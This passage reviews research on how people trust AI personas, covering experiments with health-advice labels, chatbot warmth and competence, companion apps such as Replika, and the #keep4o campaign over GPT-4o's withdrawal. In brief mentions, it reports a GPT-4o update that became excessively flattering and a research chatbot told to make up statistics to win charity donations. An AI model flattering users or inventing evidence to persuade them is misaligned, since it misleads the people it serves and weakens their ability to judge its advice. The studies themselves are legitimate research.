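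Another of the experiments came closer to measuring reliance. People ranked items by how useful they would be for surviving in a desert, discussed the problem with a computer and could then revise their rankings. Some wore a blue wristband and were told they were on the blue team with the computer. They were more likely to make their rankings more like the computer's than people who were told they were working alone. Being on the same team had no bearing on how good the computer's advice was, so the quality of the advice doesn't explain this extra influence.

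Reeves and Nass thought that such responses were universal, but later results have been more mixed. Johnson and Gardner found in 2009 that women applied gender stereotypes to a computer's voice more when they were in a good mood, but found no such pattern in men. In an experiment with 45 students, being left out of a computer ball game hurt whether the other player was a person's avatar or a program. But students excluded by a person's avatar were sadder, and were slower afterwards to help someone pick up a pen. The immediate reaction may be automatic, while later behaviour depends more on who people think they were dealing with.

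The most direct challenge came in 2023, when Heyselaar repeated the early work and found that people no longer applied social norms to desktop computers. Borges and Gill, who describe the result, think a plain text box has become too familiar to trigger social habits, and that people now respond socially only to something with a name, a face or a place in the group chat. That would explain Liv's effect on Borges's friends. But their account rests on twelve interviews and two months of using an agent that Borges built, so it is still a hypothesis. The original effects may also have been weaker than they looked, since they came from an experiment with only 22 people.

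If the habit persists with chat assistants, it will distort some of the evidence about trust. Developers often ask people to rate a reply in the same window where they received it, and this arrangement produced the most favorable ratings in the 1990s. A researcher who wants to know what users think of an assistant would learn more by asking them elsewhere, and still more by watching whether they take its advice.

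## What do experiments on AI personas find?

Hovland and Weiss measured how much a trusted name affected readers by printing the same article under two names. Researchers have since run much the same experiment with AI, telling some people that a message comes from a person and others that it comes from a machine. If people rate the machine lower, the label matters, but we can't tell from the rating alone whether they dislike machines, want the qualifications a person might have, or want someone to be accountable for the message.

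### The same advice from a nurse and a chatbot

In *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026) had 1,502 American adults read three conversations in which someone asks for health advice. The questions were whether to eat eggs while trying to lower cholesterol, whether to go to the emergency room with chest discomfort, and whether to freeze one's eggs to have children later. Depending on the group, the advice was presented as coming from a licensed nurse on a patient portal, an "AI nurse" trained on medical data, or ChatGPT. The advice had the same wording for every source, and participants read it without interacting with a live model.

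| Source | Credibility of the advice (1–5) | Should the character follow it? (1–4) | Competence of the source (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human nurse | 3.53 | 3.36 | 5.60 |
| AI nurse | 3.13 | 3.20 | 4.82 |
| ChatGPT | 3.21 | 3.22 | 4.88 |

The first two columns of figures average the cholesterol and chest cases. Participants rated the human nurse as more credible than the two AI sources, by 8–10% of the scale's length. The gap was only about 5% when they rated whether the character should follow the advice. Participants may therefore have been more willing to act on AI advice than their credibility ratings suggest, though they were deciding for a fictional character, not themselves.

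Calling the AI a nurse did not help it, but this does not show that California's ban on such titles is unnecessary, because participants had read that the nurse was an AI. A patient who meets "Nurse Amy" in a chat window may not realise that, and would have more reason to be impressed by the title. Landrum and colleagues also removed anyone who could not say where the advice came from, so their results describe people who had noticed the label.

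People who were sceptical of doctors and confident about managing their own health rated the AI nurse as more competent than other people did (a correlation of 0.18). They did not rate ChatGPT or the human nurse any higher. The researchers had not predicted this, and Landrum told the psychology news site PsyPost that the result needs replicating (Dolan 2026, *People trust human nurses more than AI*). If it holds up, some people like an AI adviser partly because it is outside the medical profession, which is also what can discipline a careless nurse.

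Greussing, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *AI talking science*, found a similar gap in Germany. They showed 1,059 adults an accurate explanation of nanoparticles in sunscreen, attributed either to a chatbot called ChatAI or to a scientist, Prof. Dr. J. Schmidt. On seven-point scales, participants rated the scientist's trustworthiness at 5.64 and the chatbot's at 5.11. They also rated the information as more credible when it was attributed to the scientist (5.38) than when it was attributed to the chatbot (4.96).

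Participants thought the professor was the more objective of the two. The researchers had predicted the opposite, expecting people to apply the "machine heuristic", a rule of thumb that machines are more objective than people because they have no feelings or interests of their own.

Neither experiment included a person without qualifications, such as a neighbour who had read about sunscreen. Besides being human, the professor and the nurse had credentials and a licence or reputation to lose, which the chatbots did not, so we can't conclude that people prefer human advice in general. The chatbots' advice deserved as much trust in these cases, because the words were the same, but a reader who can't check the chemistry has good reason to prefer a professor to a program she has never heard of.

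Some influences on trust had nothing to do with reliability. Half of the German participants saw the explanation appear gradually, with typing indicators, and the other half saw it all at once. The explanation seemed more objective when it appeared gradually, and this effect was about as large as that of replacing the chatbot with the professor.

### Feeling close to an invented student

The label also affects how close people feel to the partner they are writing to. *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026) used the Fast Friends Procedure, in which two strangers take turns answering a series of questions. In the study, 492 German students typed answers to eight questions and read a partner's answers to the same ones. Either a real student or PaLM 2, a Google language model playing an invented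 student, had written the partner's answers beforehand.

Participants then chose one of nine pictures of overlapping circles to show how close they felt to the partner. The table gives the results for personal questions, such as one about a treasured memory. The last column is calculated from the paper's overall averages.

| Who wrote the answers | Closeness when told "human" | Closeness when told "AI" |
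|---|---|---|
| A real student | 3.85 | about 3.7 |
| PaLM 2 | 4.48 | about 3.7 |

When everyone believed the partner was human, the model's answers produced more closeness than the real students' answers. The test of whether this advantage depended on the label was not statistically significant (p = 0.155), although the table seems to support the claim in the paper's full title that AI outperforms humans "only when labelled as human". There is firmer evidence that the AI label lowered closeness overall, from 4.17 to 3.72. Even with the AI label, closeness grew by about a point during the conversation.

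PaLM 2 probably did well because its characters shared more about themselves. Its answers scored 38 on a count of words about the self, emotions and other people, compared with 32 for the real students' answers. Kleinert and colleagues suggest that people hold back with strangers because the stranger might not care or might use what they say against them. These risks don't apply to a model, and the memories it shared were invented, as were the students who supposedly had them. The model had no advantage in small talk, where there was less to share.

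We can't learn about trust from this experiment because Kleinert and colleagues dropped their measure of it. They had planned to use a game in which participants could give money to the partner and hope to get some back, but nearly half gave the maximum, which left too little variation to compare the groups.

### When the machine does the job equally well

*Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2025) makes a broader comparison. It pools 146 studies in which people dealt with either a person or an artificial agent, such as a chatbot, robot or virtual character. It includes only studies in which the human and artificial partners performed the task equally well. The table gives the differences in standard deviations, and a negative number means the agent scored lower than the human.

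| Response | Difference | Studies |
|---|---|---|
| Trusting behaviour, such as relying on the partner | −0.02 | 18 |
| Stated trust | −0.11 | 25 |
| Likeability | −0.35 | 28 |
| Perceived competence | −0.46 | 23 |
| Responsibility for what happened | −0.51 | 12 |
| Generosity and other helpful behaviour | −0.65 | 9 |

Neither trusting behaviour nor stated trust showed a statistically significant difference. For behaviour, the data were about 13 times more likely if there was no difference than if there was one. For stated trust, the ratio was less than three, so people may still say they trust machines slightly less. A separate category that included taking a partner's advice also showed almost no difference.

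Because the partners performed equally well, equal reliance was appropriate and the machines' lower competence ratings were unwarranted. The two results come mostly from different studies, so we can't say that the same people relied on agents they considered less competent. But a researcher who used competence ratings to predict reliance would have wrongly expected people to rely less on the machines.

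The agents' appearance may explain part of the unfairness. When the agent looked different from the human partner, people rated it much less competent (−0.61). The difference was small and not significant when the two looked alike.

People also held agents less responsible for what happened, but their trust hardly fell. This suggests that trust in a partner doesn't depend on being able to hold that partner responsible, although participants may have assumed that a company or the researchers would take responsibility for the agents.

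These averages combine very different studies published between 2003 and 2024, and in some of them a hidden person controlled the agent. The trust results also varied a good deal between studies. Participants who only imagined the encounter rated agents much lower on relational qualities such as empathy and attention to customers' needs (−0.71), but there was almost no gap when participants dealt with an agent in real time (0.08). The nurse and scientist experiments did not involve a live conversation, so their gaps may overstate what happens when people use an assistant. However, the analysis found this pattern for relational qualities, not for trust itself.

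### Warmth is cheaper than competence

Developers can choose an AI assistant's manner. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) tested how much manner matters by giving Gemini 2.0 different instructions. For 58 of the 115 participants, mostly students, they set the chatbot's warmth and competence separately to a minimal, medium or maximal level. Each participant had 18 exchanges with the chatbot (over 2,000 across the study) on a topic such as biology or relationship advice, and rated it on seven-point scales after every two exchanges.

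| Rating | Gain from minimal to maximal warmth | Gain from minimal to maximal competence |
|---|---|---|
| Human-like | 1.31 | Not significant |
| Similar to me | 1.03 | 0.77 |
| Trusted | 0.60 | 2.31 |
| Useful | 0.53 | 3.02 |

Competence raised trust almost four times as much as warmth did. This is encouraging because people noticed when the answers got worse. Most of the gain (1.97 points) came between minimal and medium competence, and going from medium to maximal added only 0.34. People may easily spot a useless answer but struggle to tell a good one from a very good one. The instructions covered tone as well as content, so a chatbot set to low competence may have lost some trust by sounding unsure of itself.

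Warmth still raised trust somewhat beyond what the quality of the answers justified. The increase was about the same for competent and incompetent chatbots, and a medium amount of warmth produced nearly all of it.

The other 57 participants met chatbots that varied in empathy. They trusted a chatbot about half a point more when it showed that it understood their feelings. Appearing to share those feelings made it seem more human but had no effect on trust. This difference is reasonable, because a chatbot that understands what someone feels can give her better advice, and saying that it feels the same way doesn't improve the advice further.

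Kadambi and colleagues varied warmth and competence independently, which developers may not be able to do. If training a model to be warmer also made it less accurate, mistakes that users noticed would lower trust far more than the warmth raised it. If users missed the mistakes, they could trust the model more as it became less reliable.

### Kai and InfoBot

*Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication* (Silva Luna, Bilandzic and Bürger, 2026) reports two German experiments that tested whether a human-like design builds trust. In the first, 862 people read a news article about a chatbot that had answered patients' questions better than doctors. The article stressed either the benefits or the risks of AI. It also described the chatbot as warm and empathetic, as precise and objective, or in neither way. The table shows trust in AI on a seven-point scale, compared with readers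 of the risk article that had neither description.

| Description of the chatbot | Article about risks | Article about benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | +0.43 |
| Human-like | +0.28 | +0.31 |
| Machine-like | +0.48 | +0.43 |

According to the paper's abstract, machine-like wording "further improved trust", but the table, derived from the paper's regression estimates, shows that it did so only for people who had read about the risks. Precision and objectivity seem to have reassured these worried readers. The human-like description helped them less, and its effect was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

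In the second experiment, 868 people wrote to an actual chatbot to learn about brain–computer interfaces. Some used Kai, which had a human portrait and a warm style, while others used InfoBot, which had a picture of a chip and kept to short factual sentences. Kai scored 0.54 points higher on parasocial interaction, measured with questions about warmth, familiarity and responsiveness. It scored 0.15 points lower on trust, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

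People can therefore feel a stronger bond with a chatbot without trusting it more, at least over one short conversation. According to the study's statistical model, two effects may have cancelled out. Kai gave people a stronger sense that somebody was there, and people who felt this trusted the chatbot more, but something else about Kai's design lowered trust. It is also possible that people who already trusted the chatbot were more likely to sense somebody there.

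Some participants may have answered carelessly. The researchers had planned to exclude anyone who gave identical responses throughout more than one block of questions, but this would have removed about three quarters of the sample. They raised the limit to five blocks before analysing the data. Careless answers tend to hide small differences, so Kai may have had an effect on trust that was too small to show up.

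People's existing attitudes to AI mattered more for trust than its design. In both experiments, participants who liked AI, knew more about it and used it more also trusted it more, whichever version they were given.

More personality is not always better. *Vibe Check* (Rahman and Desai, 2026) had 150 people plan a trip with an assistant built on a language model, which expressed all of the "Big Five" personality traits at a low, medium or high level. People trusted the medium assistant more than the low one. They also rated it significantly more intelligent and likeable than the high one, but not significantly more trustworthy. Two of the traits are conscientiousness and agreeableness, so some people may have trusted the low assistant less because it seemed careless or unfriendly, not because it was bland.

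### Giving money to an agent one trusts less

A persona can influence people without gaining their trust. In *The Bots of Persuasion*, Genç, Niforatos and colleagues (2026) had 360 people chat for three minutes with an agent raising money for an invented wildlife charity. The agent ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, and the researchers instructed it to make up realistic statistics and stories. Its persona was optimistic or pessimistic, authoritative or submissive, and emotional or rational. Participants then divided a virtual €10 between the agent's charity and one they already preferred.

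The agent's overall personality did not affect how people divided the money. Pessimistic agents left people feeling worse and seemed less trustworthy and less competent, yet people tended to give them more. People who trusted the agent more also tended to give more, so pessimism seems to have increased giving in some other way, perhaps through pity or guilt. A developer who tested only for trust would have thought the cheerful agents were more persuasive.

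The tendency to give more was weak, and donating isn't quite the same as relying on an agent. People can accept that animals are losing their homes without thinking highly of whoever tells them, and it is easier to be generous with virtual money than with real money. Genç and colleagues found in a separate check that fewer than a quarter of people recognised the optimistic, submissive agents as submissive, so we can learn little about authority from the experiment.

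Whether people think they are talking to a person may also affect how much they give. In an earlier study that Genç and colleagues describe, agents that people took to be human raised more money. This fits the finding that people are less generous towards machines.

### Four weeks with ChatGPT

Most of these experiments lasted minutes, but people may use an assistant for years. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to have conversations that were personal, impersonal or on any subject they liked.

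Participants rated their trust in the chatbot once, at the end. Those who trusted it more also reported slightly more compulsive use and more emotional dependence, meaning distress at being without the chatbot and a feeling of needing it. Trust may lead to dependence, or people who depend on a chatbot may prefer to think well of it. Some people may also give higher ratings to everything about a product they enjoy. The researchers offered the link as a hypothesis for later experiments.

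The trial measured trust only once, at the end of the month, so it can't show whether trust grew or shrank, or whether people who caught the chatbot in a mistake trusted it less afterwards. It is therefore better evidence about dependence than about trust. Dependence was usually low, and after the first week it averaged 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5.

Randomly assigning people to different versions gave little evidence that the most human-like version creates the most dependence. Among people who spent the same time with the chatbot each day, those with the expressive voice were less dependent than those who typed. But the expressive voice also kept people talking longer (6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for text), and longer use went with more dependence. Comparing people at equal daily use leaves out the effect of this extra time, so we can't tell which version produced more dependence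 overall.

Personal topics did not clearly increase dependence either. People assigned personal conversations ended up slightly less dependent than those who chose their own topics. Among heavy users, impersonal conversations, such as those about how historical events shaped technology, were associated with greater dependence, so people can apparently come to depend on an assistant without confiding in it.

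Participants became a little less lonely on average, but the study had no group that went without a chatbot, so they might have become less lonely anyway. Those who used the chatbot most were lonelier at the end, but they weren't assigned to use it more, so the extra use may not have caused their loneliness.

### Can people tell the right answers from the wrong ones?

Most of these experiments kept accuracy the same, so they can't show whether trust was calibrated. Dolan reports Landrum's own warning that the nurse study tested how people judge health advice, not whether they can tell when an AI is wrong.

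However, the nurse study did vary how surprising the advice was, and the surprising advice was still accurate. In one version, the advice to the character was to cut carbohydrates but keep eating full-fat dairy. In another, it was that chest discomfort was probably acid reflux, given the circumstances. Participants rated the credibility of surprising advice at 3.12 and expected advice at 3.46, a gap about as large as the one between the human nurse and the chatbots. Landrum and colleagues found no sign that the lower rating for surprising advice depended on who gave it.

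The penalty was more than twice as large in the chest case as in the cholesterol case, so people doubted accurate advice more when the stakes were higher. This may be sensible, because a needless trip to the emergency room wastes an evening, while staying at home with a heart attack can be fatal. A careful person might therefore want more than a chatbot's word before staying at home. The same doubt would do harm if the surprising advice were to go to hospital.

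There is also evidence that people accept wrong advice from AI. The paper *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)* describes an MIT study in which patients often trusted an AI's medical recommendations more than a clinician's, even when the AI was wrong, and were less likely to question them. The paper also mentions a ChatGPT user who went to hospital with bromide poisoning after following advice on how to eat less salt.

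The MIT result seems to conflict with the nurse study, where people preferred the human, but an AI label and the answer itself can have opposite effects. In the closeness experiment, the AI's words made people feel closer to it even though the label put them off. A well-written answer could similarly raise trust by more than the label lowers it, whether or not the answer is correct.

An assertive tone in a language model's output can also affect how many factual errors people think it contains, according to two studies cited by Genç and colleagues. Users have to discover a mistake before they can lose trust in an overconfident assistant, as people did with overconfident human advisers.

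Companies often add a general warning that the assistant can make mistakes. Greussing and colleagues tested one in an earlier experiment. Half of the 508 participants read that ChatAI's data sources were unknown and might be of poor quality. The warning had no significant effect on trust in the chatbot or on the credibility of the information it gave. More than half of the participants wrongly answered a question about whether they had seen such information, but the result was the same among those who answered correctly. People's trust was about eight times as strongly related to their existing attitude to chatbots as to the warning.

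Even an effective general warning wouldn't help people decide which answers to trust. Suppose an assistant answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, and a cautious user decides to ignore 30 of the answers. A general warning gives her no way to choose which 30. If the assistant instead marks 30 answers as doubtful, and half of those are wrong, she can ignore the marked ones.

| What the assistant provides | Right answers followed | Wrong answers followed | Share of followed answers that are right |
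|---|---|---|---|
| A general warning | 56 | 14 | 80% |
| Doubts about particular answers | 65 | 5 | 93% |

She relies on 70 answers either way, but the specific doubts cut the number of wrong answers she follows from 14 to 5. This works only if the assistant's doubts are reasonably accurate and she takes notice of them. OpenAI's rule that its models should convey their uncertainty is more likely to improve calibration than identical small print under every answer.

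### Using an assistant without trusting it much

In August 2025, Verasight's *Americans only somewhat trust AI health advice* asked 1,000 American adults how much they trusted language models such as ChatGPT to recommend lifestyle changes for their health. Of them, 14% had high trust, 32% moderate trust, 26% slight trust and 25% no trust.

Many people were using such systems anyway. In the nurse study, run a month earlier, 44% of participants said they used generative AI at least occasionally, and 29% had never tried it. These figures cover all uses, including work and study, but OpenAI has said that hundreds of millions of people ask ChatGPT about health and wellness each week.

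People can use an assistant they don't greatly trust without being inconsistent. They can treat its answer as a starting point and then check it, or ask only when a wrong answer would do little harm. They also seem to trust AI more for some uses than for others. The ASCO Post's *Most People Trust AI Less Than Physicians, Survey Finds* reports two national surveys in which most people were reluctant to let AI diagnose their own condition but thought it could help doctors detect cancer.

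The nurse study began after a Dorito seemed to scratch Landrum's throat and she asked ChatGPT whether to worry. It told her to sip water, eat soft food and seek urgent help if she had trouble breathing or swallowing. She could follow the first two suggestions without trusting ChatGPT very much, because neither would have harmed her if the chatbot was wrong.

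## What happens to trust when a persona is changed or withdrawn?

Landrum would have lost very little if ChatGPT had disappeared the day after she asked it about her throat, because she could have put her next question to another chatbot. Someone who had talked to the same character every evening for two years would have lost more. When a company changes or withdraws a persona, people may grieve for it, resent losing something useful, or trust the company less. Accounts of these events often don't distinguish the three reactions, although someone can miss a persona badly without thinking any worse of its owner.

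### When a television character goes off the air

Researchers call viewers' distress at losing a media figure a parasocial breakup. In *Parasocial break-up from favorite television characters* (2004), Jonathan Cohen asked 381 Israeli adults how they would react if their favourite characters went off the air. They expected to feel much as people do when a real relationship ends, especially if their bond with the character was strong or they were anxious in their close relationships.

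These viewers were predicting their feelings, but *When good friends say goodbye* (2006), by Keren Eyal and Cohen, surveyed 279 students after the last episode of *Friends*. It again found that the strength of the bond best predicted distress. Lonelier students were also more upset.

The distress is usually mild. The table gives averages on a scale from 1 to 5, where a score below 3 means that people mostly disagree with statements such as feeling lonelier without the character. The first two rows come from *Farewell on screen* (Möri, 2024). The third comes from *When TV neighbours become good friends* (Gerace, 2024), converted from a total score to the same scale.

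| Series | Before the final season | After the end |
|---|---|---|
| *Peaky Blinders* | 1.72 | 2.02 |
| *Never Have I Ever* | 2.22 | 2.22 |
| *Neighbours* | Not measured | 3.46 |

The *Peaky Blinders* figures come from two different groups of about a hundred viewers. Möri questioned the same 142 people twice about *Never Have I Ever*, and they were no more distressed after the series had ended for good than while waiting for new episodes. Their bond with the character was slightly stronger after the ending.

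*Neighbours* fans were much more upset, but Gerace recruited these 1,289 fans largely through fan groups, and 40% had watched for all 37 years of the series. Even strong distress of this kind may be much weaker than ordinary grief. Ohio State University's *Television 'Breakups' Cause Some Viewers Distress* (2011) describes a survey of 403 students whose favourite programmes had stopped during a writers' strike. Emily Moyer-Gusé, one of the researchers, said the students' distress was not comparable to that of a real breakup.

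None of this is evidence about trust, because viewers seldom rely on a soap character for advice. Two experiments that Möri describes come closest. Participants read an invented news story about an actor's misconduct, and those with stronger bonds to the actor were more distressed by a breakup caused by the scandal. Distress and distrust can therefore rise together, but a cancelled series distresses viewers without giving them a reason for distrust.

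A series that ends also has no successor under the old name, while Prudence Penny and Kizuna AI both had one. But Kizuna AI's fans distrusted the original performer's employer, and that distrust is hard to separate from their attachment to her.

### Replika's companions change overnight

Replika is an app in which each user names and customises an AI companion. On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered the app's developer to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that children could reach sexual content. The company removed erotic role-play for users everywhere. Users could still talk to the same companion, but if they flirted, it replied, "let's change the subject".

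De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, used software to classify the emotions in 12,793 posts from Replika forums on Reddit in January and February 2023. Negative posts rose from 23 to 141 a day, but people were also posting about four times as much overall. The share of posts that were negative rose by 11 percentage points, whereas it had hardly changed in the same weeks of 2022.

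The paper describes the reaction as mourning. Sadness was the most common emotion after the change, at 43 posts a day, but there were also about 30 angry posts a day. The difference was not statistically significant, so we can't conclude from the posts that grief outweighed anger.

A survey in the same paper better distinguishes grief from annoyance. De Freitas and colleagues asked 120 Replika users to imagine permanently losing various things, and measured disappointment and mourning separately on 100-point scales. Users expected to be as disappointed and frustrated at losing Replika as at losing their favourite app (about 75 for each). But they expected to mourn Replika more than the app, and more than a favourite brand (64 against 47), though less than a pet (75). The respondents belonged to Replika's official communities and were only imagining a loss, so the numbers may not apply to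 casual users or to how people feel after a real loss.

De Freitas and colleagues think users reacted so strongly because they felt the original companion was gone. Earlier research found that people judge whether someone is still the same person more by moral character and personality than by memory. A companion that turns cold could therefore seem like a stranger even if it remembers everything. *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships* (2026) refines this idea, proposing that users can tolerate some inconsistency but feel a loss when several of the traits they use to recognise a companion change at once.

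A consistent character also lets users predict how the companion will react, and De Freitas and colleagues think this makes trust possible. If so, some loss of trust after the change was reasonable. A user who confided in her Replika because it had never rebuffed her learned that it could rebuff her, and that the company could make it do so without telling her. In March the company let people who had joined before February restore their old companions, but this didn't restore their reason for thinking that the character would stay the same.

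### Services that close

When the companion service Soulmate shut down, Jaime Banks collected written responses from 58 of its users. Her 2024 study, as summarised in *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), found that users often described the closure as a death, literally or metaphorically, and that many tried to recreate their companions on other platforms. People who write about a loss are probably among the most attached, so we can't estimate from this study how common such feelings were.

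Some users who lost the service tried to recreate their companions, as if the character consisted of a manner and a shared history that they could carry elsewhere. Others thought of the companion as inseparable from the app.

Do and colleagues compiled 30 cases in which a platform changed or ended people's relationships with an AI. For 19 of these cases, they compared Reddit posts from the 90 days before the event with posts from the two weeks after it, about seven million posts and comments in all. They also followed three unrelated forums to account for general trends. Expressions of anxiety, stress, grief and suicidal thoughts rose immediately after the events. Expressions of several kinds of distress rose more when the change removed or severely restricted something users needed to keep the relationship going.

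The study measured language rather than trust. Because it measured whole forums, some of the rise could come from upset people posting more and contented people posting less.

How a relationship ends also seems to matter. Do and colleagues describe an experiment in which warning people before ending an immersive conversation with an AI reduced their sense of loss, particularly among people who were more attached. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026), a study of online companion communities, found that users who had ended the relationship themselves felt more closure. Users who thought a change might be reversible kept trying to fix their companions instead.

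### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

GPT-4o was the default model in ChatGPT for 451 days. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 and removed most users' access to the old model. During the launch demonstration, the company had GPT-4o write its own eulogy. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI restored the model as an option. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, this time with about two weeks' notice.

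In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) examined 1,482 English posts from the first nine days of the protest. Two researchers read and coded every post. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described depending on it for work or other tasks. About 6% did both, so nearly half the posts that described depending on GPT-4o for tasks also expressed attachment to it as a companion.

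This overlap extends beyond protesters. Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *She's Like a Person but Better*, surveyed 204 heavy users of ChatGPT and Replika and interviewed 30. Some used Replika as a writing assistant, and some ChatGPT as an emotional confidant. Someone who drafts her business plans and discusses her divorce in the same chat may not be able to say whether losing the assistant or the confidant upset her.

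For *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) collected 61,846 posts in 38 languages from the hashtag over eight months. A language model sorted them into categories Wu had defined. About 23,000 posts gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o or for objecting to what OpenAI had done, and each could count towards two categories.

| Reason | Share of posts that gave a reason | What the user may have lost |
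|---|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship | 37% | A companion |
| Style and quality of replies | 31% | A companion or a tool |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29% | Confidence in the company |
| No equivalent replacement | 28% | A companion or a tool |
| Public value and ethics | 25% | Confidence in the company, or neither |
| Personalised help and shared work | 11% | Mainly a tool |

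The last column is an interpretation, and two of the reasons fit a companion and a tool equally well. Even personalised help was often more than practical, since 63% of the posts that mentioned it also mentioned trust or the relationship.

The protesters were not typical users. Lai's posts came from 381 accounts, and Wu's came from 6,270 accounts that posted about ten times each on average. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users. Everyone in both samples had chosen a hashtag that demanded the model's return, and people who preferred GPT-5 or never noticed the switch had no reason to use such a hashtag. The percentages show what people in the campaign talked about, but they don't measure how many users grieved.

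### Did people trust OpenAI less?

Wu sorted posts by their main subject. The largest identified group, at 15%, was about how OpenAI had responded and whether users could trust it. Posts about experiences with GPT-4o were almost as common. Lai quotes a user who told OpenAI's chief executive that this was a "really great way to lose our trust forever".

Some of the anger was about having no say. Among the posts in Lai's study that mentioned a loss of choice, 28% also used the language of rights or consent, compared with 15% of the others. Posts that mentioned a loss of choice were not significantly more or less likely to use the language of friendship or betrayal. Grief and protest therefore seem to be partly separate. But the first comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because complaining about losing a choice is already close to talking about a right to choose.

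These posts are good evidence that some users said they distrusted OpenAI, but weak evidence that the withdrawal lowered their trust. Nobody had measured these users' trust in the company before the withdrawal, and some may have distrusted it for years while enjoying its model. The four-week trial of ChatGPT doesn't show how withdrawal affects trust either, because the researchers never took the chatbot away.

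The protesters were also asking to keep using an OpenAI product. Only 2% of the posts Wu studied were mainly about alternatives or how to switch to another model. A person can apparently distrust a company and still want to rely on the persona it runs, much as a reader might dislike a newspaper's owner and keep reading her favourite columnist. But users who lost trust and left would be hard to find under a hashtag about staying, so the campaign may understate how many stopped relying on OpenAI altogether.

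Grief has the best evidence of the three reactions, at least among people who were already attached to the persona. Annoyance at losing a tool is well documented but hard to separate from grief. A fall in trust is plausible, but researchers would have to question the same users before and after a change to show it.

### Changes behind an unchanged name

Users notice some changes even when a persona keeps its name, as Replika's users did at once. In April 2025, an update made GPT-4o so flattering that OpenAI reversed it within days. When the companion platform Character.AI introduced a new model behind its existing characters, users complained that the characters had become repetitive and no longer matched their old personalities.

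The list compiled by Do and colleagues includes a change to a continuing service only if they could document a negative reaction to it, so we can't tell from the list how many changes passed unnoticed.

People also report changes when the version is supposed to be the same. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025), an analysis of a Reddit community for people with AI companions, found that 22% of the community's discussions of models concerned personality drift within a stable version. One user wrote that her companion felt "kinda...different" whenever she had been away. These users may be noticing changes that the company never announced, or they may be reading too much into ordinary variation, since a model can answer the same question differently on different days.

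Users can notice a real change in a persona but misidentify it. Many #keep4o posts described GPT-4o's successors as cold and robotic. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) tested such claims across generations of GPT models and reached the conclusion in its title. Users may have been responding to some other difference in style, or to the knowledge that OpenAI had replaced a model they liked.

These cases suggest that people are attached to more than a persona's name. ChatGPT kept its name when its model changed in August 2025, and characters that users had created in it could keep theirs. Yet one user said of a character called Rui, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Some protesters seem to have cared more about the model's manner than its performance, including one who wrote, "I don't care if your new model is smarter."

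But that user was describing what he wanted from a conversation, and he might still have preferred the smarter model for his tax return. Rui's user also knew that OpenAI had removed GPT-4o. To learn whether she recognised Rui by his manner or by the model's label, someone would have to swap the model without telling her, and tell another user that the model had been swapped when it hadn't.

People who use an assistant mainly for information have reason to reconsider how far they rely on it when its model changes. A user who has checked fifty of its recipes has learned about the model that wrote them, and the next model may be better or worse. If she still trusts "ChatGPT" exactly as much as before, she is judging the new model by the old one's record.

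She would probably find it hard to correct this from experience. Suppose the old model got 95% of her questions right and the new one gets 85%, with each mistake independent of the others. If she checks 20 of the new model's answers, there is an 18% chance that she will find at most one mistake, the number she would expect from the old model. Most people check far fewer answers. A colder tone, however, is obvious from the first reply. A company that switched to a slightly less accurate model would therefore probably get few complaints as long as the new model sounded the same.
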